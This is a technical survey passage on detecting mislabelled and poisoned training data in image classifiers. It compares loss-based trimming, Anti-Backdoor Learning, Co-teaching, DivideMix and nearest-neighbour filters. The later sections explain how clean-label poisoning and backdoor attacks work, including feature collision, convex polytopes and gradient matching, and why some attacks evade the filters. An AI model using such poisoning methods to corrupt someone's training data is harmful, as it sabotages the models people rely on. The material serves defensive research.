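In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Shen and Sanghavi ran eight rounds of ITLM. They stopped the first four rounds early, to rank the examples before the network could memorise them, and trained the last four in full. They set α five percentage points below the true clean share α*, to imitate a defender who does not know α* exactly. The method used no verified labels, and the validation set they used to choose the best model had the same corruption as the training set. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

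| Label errors | All examples | ITLM | Only the clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% systematic | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| 30% systematic | 73.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| 40% systematic | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| 30% random | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| 50% random | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| 70% random | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |

With 30% systematic errors, ITLM recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to the errors. With 70% random errors, it recovered about two-fifths. It can work with so many errors only because they are spread across the nine wrong classes. Among the examples of a given class, about 8% carry each wrong label, while 30% still carry the right one. Systematic errors at that rate would give most of those examples the same wrong label.

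On the small MNIST sample with 40% systematic errors, trimming raised accuracy from 66.7% to 74.3% after one round and 85.0% after five. Setting α ten points below α* instead of five made little difference there (85.9%), but setting it fifteen points below reduced accuracy to 79.8%. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, setting α ten points below α* gave 91.1%, lower than the 92.4% of a network trained on all the data. Trimming also did not help with 30% random errors, where accuracy was about 91% with or without it.

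ITLM can also settle on the wrong group, as the theory for mixtures of linear models suggests. Shen and Sanghavi tested this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. They mixed MNIST digits with unlabelled pictures of clothing and trimmed by the discriminator's loss. When 30% of the pictures were clothing, digits made up 97% of the kept set after five rounds. When 40% were clothing, the algorithm began to filter out the digits instead.

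### ITLM against a backdoor

Shen and Sanghavi tested ITLM against a backdoor of 250 watermarked images (5% of one class, ρ = 0.5%). They set α to 0.98, so ITLM dropped 1,000 images, at least 750 of them clean. After four rounds with early stopping and one full round, the attack success rate fell from about 97% to between 0.1% and 1.3%. Clean accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. They report that the method performed poorly without early stopping.

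This is a strong result against one kind of trigger, a small X or L stamped on the image, at one value of ρ. It depends on the network learning the poisoned images later than the clean ones, but with other backdoors the network learns the poisoned images first.

### Backdoors that the network learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and recorded the average loss on clean and poisoned images. For all nine, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images during the first few epochs, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. The network tended to learn the most successful attacks fastest. They argue that this is hard for an attacker to avoid, because a trigger must be easy to learn to work with few examples, and a fixed patch that always appears with the same label is much simpler than anything that distinguishes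 cats from dogs in general.

Trimming increases the poisoned fraction ρ when the poisoned images have low losses. Suppose a defender keeps the 85% of images with the lowest losses, and all 5,000 poisoned images are among them. The 7,500 dropped images are then all clean, and ρ rises from 10% to 11.8%.

The amount of poison is a more likely reason than the type of attack for the opposite orders the two teams saw. Li, Koren and colleagues point out that Shen and Sanghavi tested only simple attacks of the type known as BadNets, which stamps a fixed pattern on the image. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BadNets was also among the nine attacks that Li, Koren and colleagues' own network learned quickly. Shen and Sanghavi's batches of 256 images contained about one poisoned image on average, but at ρ = 10% they would have contained about 26. Li, Koren and colleagues found that the loss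 on BadNets images fell faster as ρ rose from 1% to 5% to 10%. This agrees with the finding of Arpit and colleagues, since a network learns a pattern shared by 5,000 images early but may take longer to learn one shared by 250.

Neither paper tests this explanation directly, and the training set-ups differed in other ways. If ρ does cause the change of order, one result suggests that the change happens at a low value of ρ. Li, Koren and colleagues' defence relies on poisoned images having the lowest losses, and it still worked at ρ = 1%.

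On present evidence, trimming suits random and systematic label errors, and simple backdoors with very few examples. It is unsuitable for backdoors that make up several per cent of the data. Two feature-space attacks among the nine, one of them feature collision, slowed the fall in loss somewhat, but the network still learned their images faster than the clean ones.

### Using low loss as the warning sign

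Li, Koren and colleagues found that dropping the examples with the *lowest* losses also fails, because some poisoned images have high losses early in training and many clean images have low ones later. With BadNets at ρ = 10%, they took the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest losses after 20 epochs and found that only 26% were poisoned. Choosing at random would have given 10%.

Anti-Backdoor Learning first widens the gap between the losses on clean and poisoned images. Whenever the loss on an example drops below a threshold of 0.5, the training step is reversed to raise it again. The loss on clean images stays around the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images falls too fast for the reversed steps to hold it there. With this change, all of the 500 images with the lowest losses were poisoned.

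Removing those 500 is not enough, because 4,500 others remain. A network retrained without the 500 still gave the attacker's answer every time. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore uses them as material for unlearning. After 60 more epochs of ordinary training on the full dataset, it spends 20 epochs minimising

(average loss on the other examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples)

The minus sign trains the network not to give the attacker's label to images with the trigger. A small sample is enough because the poisoned images all share one trigger and one target class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. The hardest attack, which uses combinations of ordinary image features as its trigger, still succeeded 30% of the time. On data without poison, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

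The method works only if the network learns the backdoor quickly. Li, Koren and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might design poison whose loss stays above the threshold, though they knew of no way to do this without controlling the training.

### MentorNet, Co-teaching and DivideMix

Several other methods for handling wrong labels also treat a small loss as a sign that the label is correct. They differ from ITLM in which model selects the examples and in what they do with the rejected ones.

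MentorNet adds a second network that selects training examples for the first. The second network can learn how to select from a set of verified labels, or it can follow a fixed rule that favours examples with low loss. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) argue in *Co-teaching* that the fixed rule reinforces a network's mistakes, because training on a wrong label lowers that label's loss and makes it more likely to be selected again. ITLM limits this by starting each round from new parameters. In Shen and Sanghavi's comparison on CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, ITLM reached 86.1% accuracy, MentorNet with a fixed rule 77.6%, and MentorNet with 5,000 verified labels 88.7%. The MentorNet figures came from a network that was more accurate on clean data (96% against 92.4%), so the comparison if anything understates ITLM's lead over the fixed rule.

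Co-teaching trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which it has the smallest losses and passes them to the other, which trains on them. Because the networks start from different random parameters, they make partly different mistakes, and one is less likely to confirm the other's. The share of each batch that they keep in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − ρ · min(T/10, 1)

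With ρ = 45%, the networks keep 77.5% of the batch in epoch 5 and 55% from epoch 10 onwards. They can safely train on nearly the whole batch at first because they have not yet begun to memorise. ITLM instead ranks the whole training set at once and keeps the same share in every round.

Han and colleagues found that Co-teaching's advantage over the fixed-rule MentorNet was largest with systematic errors. On CIFAR-10 with 45% of labels moved to one fixed wrong class, accuracy was 49.5% with ordinary training, 58.1% with MentorNet and 72.6% with Co-teaching. With 50% random errors, the figures were 48.9%, 71.1% and 74.0%. They also varied the share of examples dropped on MNIST with 45% systematic errors. Accuracy was 87.6% when they dropped 45% of examples, 97.9% at 56% and 69.5% at 68%. Dropping somewhat more than the true share of errors therefore worked best, in line with the condition α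 < α* in Shen and Sanghavi's theorem.

ITLM and Co-teaching both waste the images whose labels they reject. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, discard only the label. Their method works in four steps:

1. Train two networks on all the data for a short warm-up.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to each network's losses, and compute the probability that each example belongs to the curve with the lower mean.
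3. Keep the labels of examples for which this probability is at least one half, and treat the rest as unlabelled images. Each network uses the division made by the other.
4. Train on both sets, with labels for the unlabelled images that the two networks guess together from several altered copies of each image. Then return to step 2.

The bell curves replace the kept fraction α, so the defender does not need to know how many labels are wrong. But the losses must form two separate groups, and systematic errors can prevent that. With 40% systematic errors on CIFAR-10, the networks fitted the wrong labels so quickly during the ten-epoch warm-up that most losses were near zero. Li, Socher and Hoi had to penalise confident predictions to keep the groups apart. Trimming can evidently work for less time when errors are systematic than when they are random.

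Li, Socher and Hoi's results also show how much early stopping can achieve alone. They replaced 80% of CIFAR-10's labels with random ones, some of which were right by chance, so ρ was about 72%. Ordinary training peaked at 62.9% test accuracy and ended at 26.1%, while DivideMix ended at 92.9%. The peak overstates what early stopping would achieve in practice, because they found it by checking the test set after every epoch. At a noise rate of 50% (ρ = 45%), the corresponding figures were 79.4%, 57.9% and 94.4%. A single network that divided its own data ended at 93.3%, so having two networks exchange divisions contributed little, and most of the gain probably came from continuing to use the rejected images.

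All three methods trust examples with small losses. They would therefore keep the backdoor images that a network learns first, just as ITLM would.

### Real annotation errors and pretrained networks

Human labelling errors are harder to find than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks trained on human-relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 memorised the human errors more easily than synthetic errors at the same noise level. It attributes this to people mislabelling ambiguous or misleading images. A cat that looks like a dog and is labelled "dog" partly fits the pattern the network is learning, so its loss can be lower than that of a correctly labelled but unusual dog. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) also notes that methods that rely on networks fitting clean labels first often do better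 with random errors than with realistic ones.

The gains on real data vary widely. Clothing1M consists of a million images from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text. Li, Socher and Hoi started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and DivideMix raised its accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8%, a much smaller gain than on CIFAR-10 with artificial errors. On 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of images from web searches, they reported 77.3% for DivideMix, 63.6% for Co-teaching and 63.0% for MentorNet.

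The Clothing1M experiment does not show how pretraining affects the selection, because it has no comparison with a network trained from scratch. Pretrained features could help by placing a mislabelled image near others of its true class, which would keep its loss high. They could also let the network fit the wrong labels in fewer steps, leaving less time to find them.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues point out that selecting examples by loss also slows learning, because the chosen examples tend to be ones the network already gets right and so have small gradients. Their method uses every example and adds a term to the loss that keeps the network close to the predictions it made before it began to memorise.

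Small-loss selection is still widely used, and *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of methods for noisy labels. The paper states the principle in terms of examples whose loss stays consistently small, which is a stricter test than a low loss at one moment. This test would reject a mislabelled example that the network memorises late, but it would still accept a backdoor image whose loss drops to zero in two epochs and stays there.

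## How do nearest neighbours reveal wrong labels?

An older check than the loss compares an example's label with the labels of similar examples instead of the network's prediction. *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) gives a rule for this. The rule finds each example's three nearest neighbours among the other examples. After checking every example, it deletes those whose labels differ from their neighbours' most common class. A new input then gets the label of its single nearest neighbour among the remaining examples.

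Wilson designed his rule to improve decisions where classes overlap, not to find annotation errors. In one of his problems, two classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −2 and 2. Even the best possible rule gets about 2.3% of cases wrong. With unlimited data, the error rate of Wilson's rule is only about a tenth higher. However, the rule also deletes genuine members of one class that lie deep among members of the other, because they look exactly like labelling errors.

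### Distances between images

Wilson's rule needs a distance that is small between examples of the same class. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor choice for images because even a very small transformation can change it a lot (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2020, *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*). For example, if a row of six pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every value, so the squared distance from the original is 6, the largest possible. A plain grey row with every pixel at 0.5 is much closer, at 1.5. Pixel distances can still work on simple images. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, used them for MNIST digits but switched to network features for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

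A network trained on wrong labels can still provide useful features, because it learns shared patterns before it memorises individual labels. Kong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 60% random label errors. The classes overlapped completely in the first convolutional layer, but each formed its own cluster in the last convolutional layer and in the fully connected layer after it. Neighbours in the last convolutional layer were the best guide to the true labels. Kong and colleagues suspect that the fully connected layer did worse because it is so close to the output, where wrong labels have the most influence.

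### The deep k-NN filter

Bahri and colleagues nevertheless use the output itself. Their filter measures distances between logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. An image from CIFAR-10 therefore becomes a point with ten coordinates. The filter takes a set of untrusted examples and, if available, a small set with trusted labels:

1. Train a preliminary model and compute the logits of every example.
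2. For each untrusted example, find the k nearest examples, trusted or not, and their most common label.
3. Drop the example if its own label is different.
4. Train a new model of the same design on the remaining examples and the trusted set.

The filter can train its preliminary model on all the data or only on the trusted set. To choose, it splits the trusted set 70/30. With 2,500 trusted images, it trains one model on 1,750 of them and another on the same 1,750 plus all the untrusted data, then tests both on the other 750. If the second model is more accurate, the filter trains the preliminary model on all the data. Otherwise it uses only the trusted set. Without any trusted labels, it has to use all the data.

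Suppose the filter uses k = 5 to check an image of an automobile labelled "airplane". Its five nearest neighbours are labelled automobile, automobile, truck, automobile and airplane. "Automobile" wins with three votes, so the filter drops the image. The "airplane" vote comes from the image itself, because Bahri and colleagues count an example as its own nearest neighbour, whereas Wilson does not. One vote hardly matters at k = 500, but at k = 1 Bahri and colleagues' filter would keep every example.

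### How many wrong labels a vote can withstand

The vote fails if too many neighbours have wrong labels. Drory and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that the true class wins. It sums the probabilities of every combination of votes in which the true class gets more than any other.

Suppose that k = 5, that all five neighbours are really automobiles, and that each has a 40% chance of being mislabelled. If the errors are systematic and every wrong label is "airplane", the true class needs at least three votes to win, and it gets them 68% of the time. If the errors are random over nine wrong classes, two votes can be enough, and the true class wins 84% of the time. A larger k makes the vote more reliable. With k = 101, the true class wins about 98% of the time even against systematic errors.

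No value of k helps once a wrong label is more common than the right one. With systematic errors, this happens when more than half the labels in a class are wrong. With random errors over ten classes, it happens only when more than 90% are wrong, because at 90% all ten labels are equally common.

These limits assume that the errors are spread evenly within each class. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle "cat". Such errors may be a small share of all dog labels, but a poodle's nearest neighbours are other poodles, so the vote keeps the wrong label. It would even drop a poodle that someone else had correctly labelled "dog". On MNIST with 20% wrong labels, a network reached almost 100% accuracy when the errors were scattered and about 80% when they formed clusters in feature space. The drop to 80% is expected if the network behaves like a neighbour vote,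 since a fifth of the test images fall in regions where most labels are wrong.

### The theorem

Bahri and colleagues proved a guarantee for two-class problems that holds for any pattern of wrong labels. Let η(x) be the probability that an uncorrupted example at x has label 1. The best possible guess, the Bayes-optimal label, is 1 if η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The label margin at x is |η(x) − 1/2|, which is small where the classes overlap.

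The data consist of n uncorrupted examples and a set C of corrupted ones, each with D features. S₂(C) is the smallest distance between any two corrupted points. The proof also requires η to change smoothly, meaning that |η(x) − η(x′)| is at most a constant times |x − x′|ʰ for some h between 0 and 1. Bahri and colleagues call this exponent α, but it is unrelated to the kept fraction.

Choose a margin Δ and a failure probability δ. The theorem requires

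k ≥ c₁ · log²(1/δ) · log n / Δ²

k ≤ c₂ · n · min{S₂(C)ᴰ, Δ^(D/h)}

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the distribution of the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every point with a margin of at least Δ: a label agrees with the vote of its neighbours if and only if it is the Bayes-optimal label.

The lower limit on k gives enough votes to average out random variation. Halving the margin requires four times as many neighbours. The upper limit keeps the neighbourhood small. A ball containing k of n points has a radius of roughly (k/n)^(1/D), and the term S₂(C)ᴰ keeps this radius below a multiple of the distance between corrupted points, so only a few of them can fit inside. The other term in the upper limit ensures that η changes little within the ball.

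These conditions do not include ρ, the share of corrupt examples, so many scattered errors can be harmless while a few close together can break the guarantee. If two corrupted points coincide, S₂(C) is zero and the theorem allows no k. This is stricter than necessary when there are only a few isolated pairs, because two bad votes among 500 would rarely change the result.

Bahri and colleagues tested how the spacing of corrupted points affects accuracy in two dimensions. They drew 100 clean points from two overlapping classes and placed 100 corrupted points on a square grid, so ρ was 50%. With k = 10, accuracy on clean test points fell as they moved the grid points closer together, and they needed more clean data to offset the loss.

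The number of features matters a great deal. With ten logits as features, halving the distance between corrupted points lowers the upper limit on k by a factor of up to 1,024. Another of their theorems lets k grow with n and gives the rate at which the margin Δ can shrink. Up to logarithmic factors, this rate is the best possible even for clean data, but with ten features and h = 1, halving Δ takes about 4,000 times as many examples.

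Two limits of the theorem matter for deep networks. It takes the points' positions as given, but when a preliminary model is trained on untrusted data, the wrong labels affect where it places the points. It also guarantees only that the filter finds labels that are not Bayes-optimal. In a region where 30% of the correctly labelled examples belong to the less common class, a filter that works perfectly drops that entire 30%, as Wilson's rule does.

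Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, analysed random flips between two classes. If both classes have the same flip rate, the vote converges to the right answer as fast as it would on clean data. If the rates differ, the vote misclassifies a small number of points. For example, suppose 55% of genuine examples at some point have label 1, and a fifth of those labels flip to 0 while no 0 flips to 1. Only 44% of the observed labels are then 1, so the vote converges to 0 instead of 1 as k grows.

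### Experiments with the filter

Bahri and colleagues tested 11 noise rates from 0% to 100%. The table shows their results for "uniform" noise, where the errors are random, when 5% of the training data is trusted. The score is the area under the curve of test error against noise rate, so lower is better, and the worst possible score is about 11. Gold loss correction uses the trusted examples to estimate how often each class gets each wrong label, and corrects the loss accordingly. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

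| Dataset | Trusted data only | All data, no filter | Gold loss correction | k-NN filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| SVHN | 3.52 | 4.95 | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 5.43 | 5.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.22 | 9.29 | 9.59 | 9.57 |

Dividing the CIFAR-10 scores by the 11 noise rates gives average errors of about 46% with the filter and 61% without it. Both averages are high because they include noise rates near 100%, at which the untrusted labels carry almost no information. Small differences in score may be due to chance. For example, the filter's score on CIFAR-10 got slightly worse (5.27) when the trusted share rose from 5% to 10%, although extra trusted data should help.

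On CIFAR-100, the filter did worse than no filter. In separate experiments without trusted data, it was only about as good as most other methods there. Bahri and colleagues suspect that distances are less useful with 100 logits than with ten.

The filter was also weaker against "hard flip" noise, which swaps classes systematically. It still beat the other methods on the smaller datasets, but it did worse than competing methods on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on SVHN. Bahri and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the errors, which makes a majority vote less effective. The vote can't be the whole reason, because hard flip mislabels at most half of a class, so 500 neighbours that really belong to the same class should outvote the errors at most noise rates. The features probably also reflect some of the systematic errors. Gold loss correction has an advantage here too, because it estimates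 this kind of swap.

Bahri and colleagues found that results were stable over a wide range of k, and suggest using a medium-sized value such as 500 on large datasets. Very small values can be much less accurate. Mizrahi and Avidan (2021), in *kNet*, used neighbours in a late layer to classify CIFAR-10 test images after training with 40% uniform noise (ρ = 36%). Accuracy was 39.0% with k = 1, 62.0% with k = 11 and 66.9% with k = 101, compared with 66.4% for the network's own predictions. At 80% noise (ρ = 72%), the network's accuracy fell to 23.7%, and neighbours did no better at any k, because voting cannot make up for features that have already failed. When the same experiment started from a network trained with a noise-resistant method and a few trusted images, neighbours raised accuracy slightly, from 84.9% to 86.2%.

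### Correcting labels instead of dropping them

At ρ = 60%, even a perfect filter leaves only 40% of the data. Kong and colleagues therefore keep every image and replace its label with the most common label among its 100 nearest neighbours. They then reset the network to its initial parameters, train it on the corrected labels and repeat the process for ten rounds in total. Better labels should give better features, which allow better corrections. The danger is that relabelling can give a correctly labelled image a wrong label, when a filter would at worst have discarded it.

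A further problem is that the vote makes the data too easy. It smooths away unusual examples, and the network soon does no more than reproduce the corrected labels. To slow this down, Kong and colleagues minimise a mixture of two losses,

(1 − γ) · (loss on the corrected labels) + γ · (loss on the original labels)

The weight γ starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 1.2 in each round.

They tested two versions, IterKNN, which lets all examples vote, and SelKNN, which combines the vote with trimming. In SelKNN's first round, only the 20% of images in each class with the lowest total loss over training keep their labels and vote on the rest. This share rises by ten percentage points per round. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Both versions use a noise-resistant loss, so the table includes results for that loss without label correction. PENCIL is a rival method that corrects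 labels during training without using neighbours.

| Label errors | Ordinary training | Robust loss only | PENCIL | IterKNN | SelKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 83.0 | 87.9 | 92.5 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| 40% random | 66.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| 60% random | 47.0 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 80.2 | 85.7 |
| 80% random | 21.3 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 59.7 |
| 40% systematic | 70.5 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

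Much of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the loss. At 60% random errors, letting all examples vote added only 0.4 points to the result from the loss alone, while restricting the vote to low-loss examples added nearly six. Neighbours helped most with systematic errors, which were swaps between similar classes such as cats and dogs. PENCIL was almost as good throughout, so voting has only a small advantage over other ways of correcting labels.

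On Clothing1M, where about 38% of the labels are wrong, SelKNN raised accuracy from 68.8% to 76.8%, compared with 73.5% for PENCIL. It searched for neighbours only among the 10,000 images with the lowest loss in each of the 14 classes, because searching the whole million was impractical.

A suspect label can be replaced with more than one candidate. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) uses neighbours to propose a weighted list of labels for each suspect text. It accepts a single label only if that label's weight is above a threshold, and otherwise keeps the two most likely ones.

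### Features from pretrained models

Developers now often fine-tune a pretrained network, which means training it further on their own data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, show that fine-tuning can stop nearest neighbours from revealing wrong labels. They fine-tuned an image network on CIFAR-10 and flagged an example whenever most of its ten nearest neighbours had a different label. When 20.3% of the labels were randomly wrong, this flagged 22.3% of the examples after two epochs but only 8.8% after forty. With human labels, of which 39.4% were wrong, it flagged 45.0% after two epochs and 9.0% after forty. By the fortieth epoch, the network had memorised almost all the wrong labels and moved those images away from their true classes in feature space. Neighbour filters, like trimming, therefore need to be applied before the network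 memorises the wrong labels.

The vote can also flag too many examples. When 58.4% of labels were randomly wrong, it flagged 84.9% of examples after two epochs. With only about 42% of labels right, most neighbours of a correctly labelled image have a different label. Bahri and colleagues' rule avoids this by using the most common label among the neighbours, even if it falls short of a majority.

For networks that have already memorised their labels, Li, Fan and colleagues propose recording how each example's gradient is distributed across the parameters. They ignore the gradient's overall size, which shrinks as the network fits the label. They compare this distribution with the average for each class, relabel the example as the closest other class, and flag it if the new label fits better. After forty epochs on CIFAR-10, the number of flagged examples was between 54% and 96% of the number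 of wrong labels. On human labels for CIFAR-100, the method found 54% of errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between closely related ones.

The features can also come from a network that has never seen the untrusted labels. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) introduced this approach as SimiFeat. One version uses a vote, flagging examples whose labels differ from the most common label among their neighbours. Another ranks the examples and uses a separate cut-off for each class. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), which adapts SimiFeat to images containing several labelled objects, reports that ranking worked consistently better than voting in the original tests. It also warns that the results depend on the choice of feature extractor and distance measure.

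*XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds neighbours to methods such as DivideMix that select examples by low loss. It finds the neighbours using features from DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels, and uses them in three ways. First, it estimates the noise rate from how often neighbours' labels agree. If 20% of labels are wrong, two neighbours from the same class both have the right label only 64% of the time, so the estimate has to correct for errors in either label. Second, it extends the low-loss selection to neighbours with the same label. Third, it guesses labels for the rejected images by averaging the network's predictions on their neighbours.

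The gains were largest with extreme random noise. At a stated rate of 90%, XMix raised the accuracy of ProMix, a strong existing method, from 93.4% to 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.9% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100. At 98% on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 56.5%. This noise is "uniform" by XMix's formula, so a stated rate of 98% means ρ is about 88%. The right label then has a share of 11.8% and each wrong one 9.8%, which is nearly equal. Some of the gain may come from DINOv2's pretraining on other images.

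With 40% systematic label errors, using neighbours barely changed ProMix's accuracy, which stayed at 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 76.2% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100. Neighbours raised DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 55.1% to 64.2%, still well below that of ProMix alone.

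## Can nearest neighbours find poison that is correctly labelled?

Nearest neighbours can detect clean-label poison even though its labels are correct. The attack places an altered frog image among airplane images in feature space, where its "frog" label differs from its neighbours' labels as clearly as a wrong label would.

### Why the poison has to move

The attacker cannot alter the airplane image, but can use poisoned frog images to shift the decision boundary around it. The frogs do this best when they are near the airplane in feature space, so feature collision places them as close to it as possible.

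The convex polytope attack instead surrounds the airplane with poisons in feature space. Suppose the final layer gives a feature vector φ the score w·φ + b, and the network outputs "frog" when the score is positive. If the airplane's vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. Training makes the poisons' scores positive because their label is "frog", so the airplane's score becomes positive too, even if no single poison is very close to it. A later version, Bullseye Polytope, arranges the poisons so that the airplane is near their centre, where it is more likely to stay surrounded if the victim's network differs a little from the attacker's.

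### Choosing k and balancing the classes

Peri and colleagues' filter takes much the same vote as Bahri and colleagues', but measures distances in the layer before the output. The votes for a poisoned frog's label come mainly from other poisons, which can make up as many as 49 of its neighbours if there are 50 poisons. At k = 60, those 49 could outvote 11 airplanes, but once k exceeds 100 they are always a minority. They could still be the largest group if the other neighbours came from several classes, but Peri and colleagues found that a neighbourhood usually contained only two classes.

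A defender does not know the number of poisons, so Peri and colleagues looked for a safe k relative to the size of a class. They used ten classes of 50 images, with five poisoned ships surrounding a frog. The defence came close to its best success rate at k = 10, twice the number of poisons. Above k = 50, the class size, it stopped the attack on all eight network designs. Clean accuracy dipped once k passed twice the class size and fell sharply beyond four times that size. A neighbourhood of 200 contains two-fifths of the training set, so it can include nearly all the images of several classes, which then get about the same number of votes. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the class size.

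If k is too small, the neighbourhood may contain only a tight cluster of poisons that agree with one another. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) tests a filter that checks for this by flagging an example when the majority label changes as the neighbourhood doubles in size. The filter worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but also flagged clean examples. Beta Poisoning is not a clean-label attack. It blends images of one class, gives the result another class's label and aims to lower overall accuracy. The blends crowd together near the middle of the first class. A simpler rule, which flags examples unusually close to their neighbours, made no mistakes on either dataset, but it depends on this crowding, which is a by-product of this particular attack.

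The vote also needs enough members of the target's class. Suppose a training set has only 10 frogs but 50 images of every other class, and k = 100. A poisoned ship among the frogs has at most 10 frog neighbours, and the other 90 come from further away. If more than ten of those 90 are ships, the poison stays. Peri and colleagues therefore repeat the images of small classes until all classes are the same size. Without this step, protection weakened when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Repeating the images made protection nearly perfect at every ratio and improved clean accuracy by 8% where the imbalance was severe. Their experiments shrank only the target's class. If the poison is in the small class, repeating its images also repeats the poison, and k may have to grow to match.

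### Two successful tests and their conditions

The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons with k = 5,000, the size of a CIFAR-10 class. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of each class and rejects points outside it, removed only 168 of the same poisons.

The convex polytope test was closer to common practice. Peri and colleagues trained networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned them on another 500 that included five poisons. The attacker did not know the victim's parameters and prepared the poisons on other networks. Across 102 sets of five poisons, the filter with k = 50 removed all 510 poisons and stopped every attack. It also removed 4.3% of the clean images, about 21 for every five poisons, and clean accuracy was 93.9%.

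Two of the alternatives show how much the result depends on the attack. The filter that discards images far from the centre of their class found 509 of the 510 poisons here, but only half of the collision poisons. It also removed 9.1% of the clean images, up from 1.0% before, which may explain part of the improvement. Removing a random tenth of the data stopped a third of the attacks. This has a 41% chance of removing at least one of five poisons, so losing one poison may often be enough to stop the attack.

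The tests favoured the filter in two ways. Peri and colleagues counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence, and such attacks succeed when their poisons are close to the target, where the vote can find them. The filter also measured distances in a network trained only on clean data. In a network trained on the poison, poisoned images may not stand out, just as wrong labels can be hard to detect once a network has memorised them. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes how, in backdoors with changed labels, training pulls every image with the attacker's label towards the average feature vector of that class, until poisoned and genuine images nearly coincide. Training should pull altered frogs towards other frogs in the same way. The filter is therefore weaker than these tests suggest for a defender without a trustworthy network.

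Deep k-NN did worse in later tests with more poison. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used Bullseye Polytope with 500 poisons (ρ = 1%) against a network in which only the last layer could be retrained. They considered this setting ideal for filters because so many poisons cluster around one target. Two other feature-space filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero, but deep k-NN cut it only to 75%.

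The filter also did little against a backdoor attack that stamped a small patch on 5% of the training images. The attack success rate was 73% with the filter and 70% without it when the patch was a checkerboard, and 77% with the filter and 80% without it when the patch was a logo. A frog with a patch in the corner still has every feature of a frog, so its nearest neighbours can still be other frogs.

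### Matching gradients instead of features

Collision and polytope attacks rely on a feature space that the attacker knows or can imitate. If the victim trains a network from random parameters, the network develops its own feature space, and a collision prepared in the attacker's network may not exist there. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks on an 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 1%. Feature collision succeeded 1% of the time, Bullseye Polytope 4%, and the paper's own method, gradient matching, 90%.

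Gradient matching imitates what a mislabelled example would do to the parameters. If the attacker could add the airplane itself with the label "frog", its gradient g_t would steer training towards the wrong answer. The attacker instead alters a set of real frogs so that their combined gradients point the same way, by minimising

1 − cos(g_t, Σ gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient on the i-th poison and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, holds its parameters fixed and adjusts the poisons' pixels over 250 steps, never by more than a small limit. Each step crops and flips the images at random, so that the poison survives the same treatment during the victim's training. The attacker repeats the process from eight random starts and keeps the set with the best match.

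Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient keeps pointing partly in the direction of g_t, and the steps are small enough, ordinary training also lowers the loss for classifying the airplane as a "frog". They optimised this alignment at only one setting of the parameters, but found that it persisted throughout the victim's training.

A neighbour vote may not be able to detect this. The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, while the vote uses the output of only one. The attack also depends on the sum of the poisons' gradients, so no single poison has to resemble the target. For example, 100 poisons could have gradients of equal length along 100 different axes, with a target gradient that has equal components along all of them. Each poison's gradient would have a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, but their sum would point in exactly the same direction as the target's.

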